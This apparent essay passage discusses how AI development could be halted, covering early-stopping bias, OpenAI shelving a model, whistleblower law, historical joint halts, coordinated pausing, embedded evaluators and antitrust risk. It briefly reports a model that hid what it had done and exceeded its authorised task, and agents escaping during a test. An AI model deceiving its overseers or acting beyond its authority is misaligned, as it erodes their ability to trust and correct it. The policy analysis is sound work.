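One objection to early stopping is that it can exaggerate a treatment's effect. Results fluctuate, and a trial is most likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance has pushed them to an extreme. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Dirk Bassler and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for apparent benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions and were not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If the full trials showed a treatment cutting deaths by 20 per cent, the stopped ones would typically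 show a cut of about 43 per cent. The exaggeration was greatest in trials with few deaths or other recorded events.

Critics replied that this comparison overstates the bias, because trials that run to completion include those that missed a stopping boundary by bad luck. Both sides agree that a trial with very few events can mislead. Stopping early for harm may exaggerate the harm in the same way, but a committee can decide whether to keep giving patients a drug without knowing exactly how dangerous it is.

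AI developers should expect something similar. A model that fails a noisy safety test will often do somewhat better on a second one, even if nobody has changed it. Executives may then decide the first stop was a mistake, which is unfair to the person who called it. Setting a retest rule in advance would prevent that argument.

An AI committee would also need the results themselves, not a summary from the team that wants to release the model. Embedded evaluators could supply these results, but their access doesn't necessarily give them the authority to stop anything.

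### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

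The model was otherwise an improvement, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model wrote better and completed more demanding tasks without help. It was also less likely to give up when it met obstacles, which OpenAI described as being less "lazy". Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

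It isn't publicly clear who decided to stop the launch. Jain explained the decision, but Reporter.gr attributes it only to OpenAI. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025. If the committee or Jain could have stopped the launch over Sam Altman's objection, OpenAI has a check that might work again under a less willing chief executive. A stop that needed Altman's agreement isn't evidence of such a check.

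OpenAI clearly faced commercial pressure to release Astra 6.1. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced its decision the day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but thinks no private company should make such a decision, partly because rivals may be less careful. He wants governments to assess models before release. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it abandoned one release but kept the work behind it.

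A day after the announcement, the New York Times published a less flattering account of OpenAI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Times as reporting that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. The two reports can both be true, because a company may have someone able to block a finished product and still ignore the staff who run its tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

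### What protects AI staff who raise a concern

US law gives these staff patchy protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that private-sector protections are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. It is unclear, for example, whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that agents might escape during a test and warned a government body.

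California's SB 53 goes further, but its threshold is high. It protects warnings about a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team may not be protected. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and tell them what happens to their reports.

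A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

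These measures protect people who report a danger, but someone who halts a training run because of one would have to rely mainly on company policy. In its policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, OpenAI offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. In its safety policy of the same year, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither policy amounts to a no-fault rule for an engineer who stops a run, and a company can rewrite its own policy.

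Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing the non-disparagement agreement that the company then tied to vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but few employees could count on the same outcome.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

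### Protections that work and protections on paper

A person who calls a stop needs more than a promise that nobody will punish them.

| What the caller needs | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|
| No penalty for an honest call that proves unnecessary | Callers must justify every false alarm, or their bonuses and reviews suffer |
| Someone who responds at once and can help | The caller waits alone, or a manager gives the job to another team |
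| A stop that holds until someone has reviewed the evidence | The caller has to prove the danger before work stops |
| Questions for those who ignored a trigger | Managers investigate stops but not decisions to continue |
| A route around the caller's own manager | The safety team reports to the executive responsible for the launch |
| Legal and financial protection that lasts after the caller leaves | Contractors have no cover, or departing staff must stay silent to keep their shares |

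Outsiders can check some of this by asking how often the trigger occurred and how often someone stopped. In aviation, those two figures showed a problem that was not apparent from the written policy.

Toyota's managers were suspicious of a record with no stoppages. Jeffrey Liker recounts in *The Toyota Way* (2004) that Russ Scaffede, a former GM manager who ran Toyota's engine plant in Kentucky, was proud of going a month without forcing the assembly line to shut down. Fujio Cho, the head of the Kentucky operation, told him that every plant has problems, so he must be hiding his.

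If a company has never reached its trigger, it can stage a drill. Without warning, a manager gives a team a realistic bad result and records whether anyone stops, how quickly help comes and how the person who stopped fares in their next performance review.

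## Getting rivals to stop together and to see that the others have

An engineer, a safety department or a committee can stop only its own organisation, so rivals often need to agree to stop together. A joint stop needs four things:

- a known membership, so that everyone can tell who has to stop
- a defined activity, so that everyone agrees on what counts as continuing
- a way for members to see whether the others are complying
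- a consequence for a member that breaks the agreement.

Biologists have stopped work together, as have racing teams, and nuclear and chemical companies have tried to hold one another to safety standards. Those standards seldom required anyone to halt, but they posed the same problem, because each company could save money by neglecting its own precautions while the others complied.

### The biologists' halt of 1974

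In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so he postponed the experiment. In 1973 other scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

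In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group asked only for caution before inserting other animal DNA, and the rest of molecular biology carried on. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique and stood to gain from using it, so the letter was hard to dismiss as an attempt to hold back rivals.

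The letter also proposed an international meeting. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with precautions that became stricter as the risk rose. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach, and scientists who ignored them could lose their grants.

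According to Berg, scientists everywhere observed the halt, although nobody inspected laboratories or could fine anyone. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Scientists also gain little from experiments they don't publish, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Most researchers lost only a few months on a small part of their work.

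Critics point out that the group was small, publicly funded and not yet commercial. Berg likewise wrote in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008) that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs with the technique. The NIH guidelines issued two months later didn't bind private companies.

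Competition soon strained compliance even among academics. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can create a stopping norm within months, but nobody knows whether the halt would have survived such a race.

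### Formula One's summer shutdown

Rival Formula One teams spend heavily to make their cars slightly faster, but every year they all stop for 14 consecutive days in July or August. During the shutdown, a team may not run a wind tunnel, simulate airflow on a computer, or design, make or assemble car parts. The ban also covers its consultants and subcontractors. Marketing, finance and building maintenance can continue, and a team may repair a badly damaged car if the FIA, the sport's governing body, agrees.

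The members are the teams in the championship, so everyone knows who they are. Each team gives the FIA its shutdown dates in advance, and the FIA can punish a breach under the sporting rules. The FIA can't watch every engineer's laptop, but a team that cheated would have to keep its suppliers quiet as well as hundreds of employees, some of whom will later work for a rival.

Rivals also report one another. In May 2013 Mercedes took part in a private tyre test with its current car, although the rules banned such testing during the season. Red Bull and Ferrari protested, and a tribunal reprimanded Mercedes and barred it from a later test that other teams could attend. The ban offset some of the track time Mercedes had gained.

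Teams accept the shutdown largely because they give up little. They miss no races, they all lose the same fortnight, and staff who travel for much of the year get a holiday with their families. A team might gain something by being the only one to work through the break, but if every team worked, they would all spend more and finish in roughly the same order. A team that rejects the rules can't enter the championship, so no outsider can overtake the members while they rest.

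A short, familiar stop can also be extended in an emergency. When the coronavirus halted racing in 2020, the FIA moved the shutdown to the spring and eventually lengthened it to 63 days. The teams already had a list of forbidden activities and a procedure for exemptions, which must have made it easier to agree. An industry that expects to need a long stop one day could practise with short ones.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

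In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other US nuclear companies realised that a second accident, at anyone's plant, could turn the public against them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees (1994) called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk.

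INPO sends its own staff and experienced people from other operators to spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to all the chief executives at an annual meeting. Rees describes this as powerful pressure, because an executive whose plant did badly had to face peers who ran similar plants and knew what was possible.

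Operators face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. The companies' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can fine an operator or close its plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much of this depended on the regulator. INPO criticised its management repeatedly during the 1980s, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then found the company's recovery plan inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board, blaming senior management. The company's chairman and its president soon left, and the plant restarted in 1989.

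Peer pressure had failed for years before the regulator acted. Once the plant was shut, though, INPO pressed for a change of leadership, which the regulator had not achieved. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. The decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, because the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators had gained experience.

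### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. US chemical companies feared for their shared reputation, much as the nuclear companies had. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They assessed their own progress. During its first decade the programme required no outside inspection, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

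In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced their emissions faster than non-members. US plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

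Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found something similar with different statistical methods. In a 2013 study, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 per cent, but in another study that year, they estimated that it cut the likelihood of accidents by 69 per cent. The difference may be because an explosion is visible and damages the company's own plant, while neighbours may never notice slightly higher emissions. The association has since required outside auditors to certify members' management systems.

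| Case | Members | Restricted or required | Who could see compliance | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA halt | A few expert laboratories, with no formal list | Two kinds of experiment | Colleagues, and anyone who read the published results | Lost reputation |
| Formula One shutdown | Every team in the championship | A list of design and production work | The FIA, staff, suppliers and rivals | Sporting penalties |
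| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | Detailed operating standards | Inspectors, and all the chief executives | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and the regulator |
| Responsible Care in its first decade | Members of the trade association | Broad codes of practice | Mainly the company itself | Almost none |

INPO and Responsible Care grew out of the same kind of fear. Inspections and sanctions surely helped INPO work better, but it also had the advantage that most nuclear operators sold electricity in territories where they had no competitor. A company that spent more on safety therefore didn't lose customers to another INPO member. Chemical companies competed directly, as AI developers do, so an AI version of INPO would probably need stronger sanctions than the original.

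### A scheme for coordinated pauses

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a joint stop for AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which Felstead regards as the most developed proposal of its kind. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
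4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work once they meet safety thresholds that they defined beforehand.

Suppose one company finds that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. It pauses work on the model and notifies its two closest rivals, which stop developing models of similar ability. Each company resumes when it can show that its safeguards reliably prevent such attacks.

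The third step changes the payoffs most, because a company that reports a dangerous result no longer has to stop alone. That should make it more willing to run the test and disclose the result. But the same step gives every company a stake in the others' results. A company that had fallen behind might gain by letting its model fail, if the failure also stopped the leaders. Restricting the pause to similar models makes this harder to do, but someone then has to decide which models are similar, and each company will argue that its own is different.

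Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to run the scheme. Each developer could pause voluntarily under public pressure, much like Responsible Care without sanctions. Developers could sign an agreement with one another, or each could contract with the same auditor, who would test all the models and trigger the pauses. A law could also require them to pause. Stronger private commitments make a pause more credible but increase companies' antitrust risk.

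A shared auditor would know at once that a model had failed and could notify every member without relying on the company concerned. It would still need a way to check that the other companies had paused. Testing a model shows what it can do, but to find out whether training has stopped, the auditor has to look at the computers.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 according to Scientific American, discusses AI systems that might soon build their own successors. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other frontier developers did too and there were systems to verify it.

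Favaro and Clark's conditions cover some of the four needs. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had. The participants would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark didn't define which activities would stop or propose a penalty for cheating.

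Critics doubted that Anthropic would ever have to act on the statement. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company had its stock-market launch in mind and was promoting an option it didn't intend to take. The political economist Andrew Hall found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed shortly before, because several developers had begun to accept stricter reviews of their models.

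A sincere participant in an assurance game would make a conditional promise, so the condition doesn't by itself make the promise empty. Favaro and Clark argue that one company's pause would mainly change which company was ahead. But a rival can't take up an offer without knowing what it would have to do. Anthropic could make its offer much more useful by naming the companies that must join, the work it would halt, the length of the halt and the evaluator whose verdict it would accept.

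Its position has also become harder to read. In his November essay Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This may be consistent with the June statement, which concerned a pause that other countries would join and verify. But a rival considering a joint pause would reasonably want to know whether the June offer still stands.

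The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Favaro and Clark themselves cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification can work. The treaty allowed American and Soviet inspectors to live beside a missile plant in the other country and examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. AI development has no equivalent checkpoint for inspectors. Anthropic acknowledges that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that it uses general-purpose equipment, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

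### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to inspectors living beside the factory. In September Amodei called them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace development, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders access, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but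 can't veto its findings, and METR may challenge the redactions publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives their tasks:

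- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

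The terms give evaluators less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and may interview only staff whom OpenAI selects, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement and praised the choice of evaluators, but argued that the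 arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic.

### What an evaluator can confirm

These evaluators mostly study whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work. Checking whether rivals have all stopped is a different job, and the access evaluators have is more useful for some parts of it than for others.

| What rivals would want to know | What an embedded evaluator could establish |
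|---|---|
| Did a model fail the agreed test? | Yes, if the evaluator can run the test or watch it |
| Has a known training run stopped? | Yes, with access to its logs and saved copies |
| Has the company kept to its rules for using a new model? | Partly, from records and private interviews |
| Is the company training another model elsewhere? | Only with a full account of its computing power |
| Will the stop last? | Only while the evaluator stays |
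| Has a company without evaluators stopped? | No |

A hidden training run is the hardest thing to rule out. Suppose a company with 100,000 AI chips agrees to pause training for 30 days. The chips could supply 72 million chip-hours of computing in that time. Even if an evaluator matched 95 per cent of those hours to customers and permitted research, 3.6 million would remain unexplained, enough to run 10,000 chips for 15 days. The evaluator would also need to know about any chips the company rented from others. If every hour were accounted for, the evaluator would still have to decide whether the permitted research was what the company said it was.

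Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often have too little time, information and access to models to be rigorous. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that involves.

Evaluators may also lack independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, though Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Payment alone need not ruin an inspection, since INPO's members pay for INPO. But AI developers can choose their inspectors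 and negotiate their access, which nuclear operators can't do.

Evaluators also have to tell rivals something useful without giving away secrets. The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published. Both companies disputed parts of this account, and the talks with Anthropic soon moved towards more openness. One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks but make it harder for a shared auditor to apply the same standard to every company.

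INPO's chief executives see one another's grades, which suggests a possible compromise. Separate teams of AI evaluators could ask the same questions and give the other participants only the answers. For a joint stop, the most important answer would be whether any work covered by the agreement had continued. The companies would have to agree on the wording before the stop began, and they haven't yet agreed even on which activity to stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into operation.

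The companies also haven't agreed on what happens if the answer is yes. An evaluator can embarrass a developer by publishing a bad report, but no insurer then raises the developer's premiums and no governing body excludes it from the field. A developer can also withdraw its consent to testing. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

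### Companies and countries outside the agreement

A joint stop needs to include only the AI companies that could catch up with its members, or create the same danger, before the stop ends. A week-long stop might need only two or three developers, while a stop of several years would have to include almost everyone with enough chips.

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell either company what Google, Meta or xAI is doing. Developers that signed the White House accord in September promised to use independent auditors, but the accord is voluntary. An auditor who reviews a company's safety controls may also have no authority to check whether the company is training a new model. If one of these companies refused to join a stop, the others would have to decide whether it was close enough to them in capability to undermine the stop.

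The same question arises about China, and researchers disagree about the answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers closely, for example by learning from American models' outputs and adopting methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and might slow down as well. The article concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and probably keep its lead.

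In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is likely to be necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

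Much of this disagreement is about how long a stop has to last. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, a complete six-month halt in the United States would use up nearly all of a six-to-seven-month lead. The halt would use up less of it if their pace depends heavily on American models. During a long stop, members would need more than these estimates to be reassured. They would need evidence of what Chinese developers were actually doing. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, and trade records can suggest how many chips it holds, but these sources can't show whether the chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

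## Keeping a joint stop within competition law

An agreement between rivals to stop work may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to hold back their products is a standard example. A company that stops on its own doesn't have this problem, because Section 1 applies only when at least two parties agree.

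If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake 20 per cent fewer loaves, bread becomes scarce and both can charge more. A judge would rule the agreement illegal without considering the bakers' reasons, even if they sincerely wanted people to eat less bread. Lawyers call such an agreement illegal per se, meaning illegal in itself. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output this way because such agreements almost always harm buyers.

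Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If the two bakeries shared a delivery van, for example, a court would ask whether this made bread cheaper or gave the bakers a way to coordinate their prices. The choice of test can decide the case. Holland & Knight think that a court that has found an agreement's only purpose is to restrict production is unlikely to uphold it on safety grounds.

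Customers who win can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, they would lose $120 million and could recover $360 million. They could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, though they usually reserve these for price-fixing and similar schemes.

Rival sports clubs have more freedom to agree on limits. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered a limit on how many football games each college could show on television, set by the NCAA, which runs US college sport. The limit restricted output, but the Court applied the rule of reason because clubs can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. Although the NCAA still lost, a hockey league that makes helmets compulsory can rely on the same reasoning. AI developers would find it harder to use this argument, since none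 of them needs its rivals' cooperation to sell a chatbot.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

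The Court held that even under the rule of reason, judges consider only how an agreement affects competition, and can't ask whether competition is a good thing. It said that many products can injure people if they are made badly, so an exception for dangerous ones would amount to repealing the Act. An AI developer defending a joint pause therefore has to show that the pause is good for competition, and showing that it makes people safer isn't enough.

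A good cause didn't help a group of Washington lawyers either. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people at public expense jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They could argue that better pay would mean better representation for their clients, but in 1990 the Supreme Court found their boycott illegal per se. The lawyers were openly seeking more money for themselves, unlike AI developers proposing a pause. But a pause could also be profitable, because each developer would save the cost of its next training run and could keep charging the same subscription without worrying that a rival was about to release something better.

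A lawyer defending a pause could still argue that preventing a catastrophe helps competition, because a shared safety test would let companies compete on safety as well as on price and capability, and because a bad enough accident could destroy the market or lead governments to close it. Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. He thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts when a model fails an evaluation.

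But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court didn't make an exception for bridges. The stronger argument is that competition can't correct a mistake that nobody survives. A company would find out whether judges accepted this argument only by going to court, perhaps for years. Felstead expects that prospect to deter companies even from collaborations they might successfully defend.

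### Which kinds of pause are most exposed

Felstead compares the versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, in which a failed safety test stops work at several companies.

| Design | Legal exposure | What rivals can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | Very little |
| Each company contracts with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test stops another's product | The auditor's results and the contracts |
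| The companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | Highest, because a court may find it illegal per se | Written commitments, with penalties if the companies include them |

The joint stops that rivals can rely on most also carry the most legal risk. To win, a plaintiff has to prove that the companies made an agreement and show what they agreed to. A document listing the members, the banned activity, the inspections and the penalties would provide most of that proof. The companies could leave out the inspections and penalties, but then each would have less reason to trust the others.

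Competitors can't solve the competition law problem by leaving their agreement to stop unwritten. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to put restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it with one another. The Supreme Court still held that they had conspired, because each went along with the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation. A shared auditor could end up in the cinema chain's position.

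Conditional promises create a similar difficulty. "We will stop if you do" may reassure rivals, but in court it suggests that the company wouldn't have stopped alone. Judges treat conduct that makes sense only as part of a joint plan as evidence of a conspiracy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that it will admit embedded evaluators but that the rest of pacing has to happen across the industry. If Anthropic and its rivals slowed down in the same month, a plaintiff would probably quote that statement as evidence that they had conspired.

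The 2026 proposals carry very different legal risks. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is its own policy, so it is fairly safe as long as Anthropic doesn't make it part of a deal with competitors. Embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate either, as Holland & Knight points out. Jakub Pachocki's common limits on perplexity would be much riskier if the companies agreed on them privately, because each would be promising its rivals not to build a better model.

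### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

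They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a subscription less valuable. Their main evidence is Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September and his rivals' public replies to it. They also say the coordination began earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they cite the July letter from laboratory staff, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

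The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could escape human control if powerful companies settled the safety rules in private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

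That concession weakens the July letter as evidence, because the letter was a request for the US government to support an international effort. Since a 1961 case about railway companies, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The letter can still help show what the companies believed about their rivals.

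The statements of 12 September are more useful to the plaintiffs, who can argue that Amodei issued an invitation and three rivals accepted it in public, much as the film distributors did. But it is hard to say what the rivals accepted, since Musk and Hassabis promised nothing definite and Altman promised only to admit embedded evaluators, which needn't slow a product down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals may act alike without one. The subscribers would also have to prove that they lost something. OpenAI had paused some of its training before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused that pause.

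The claim looks weak on this public evidence, though private messages between the companies could strengthen it. The court's early rulings have been about procedure and have not decided whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

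Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating. Their lawyers now have to assume that customers will sue over any public expression of agreement, and may advise executives to say less to one another. That makes it harder for rivals to become confident that the others will stop too, which an assurance game requires.

### Carmakers that agreed not to be too clean

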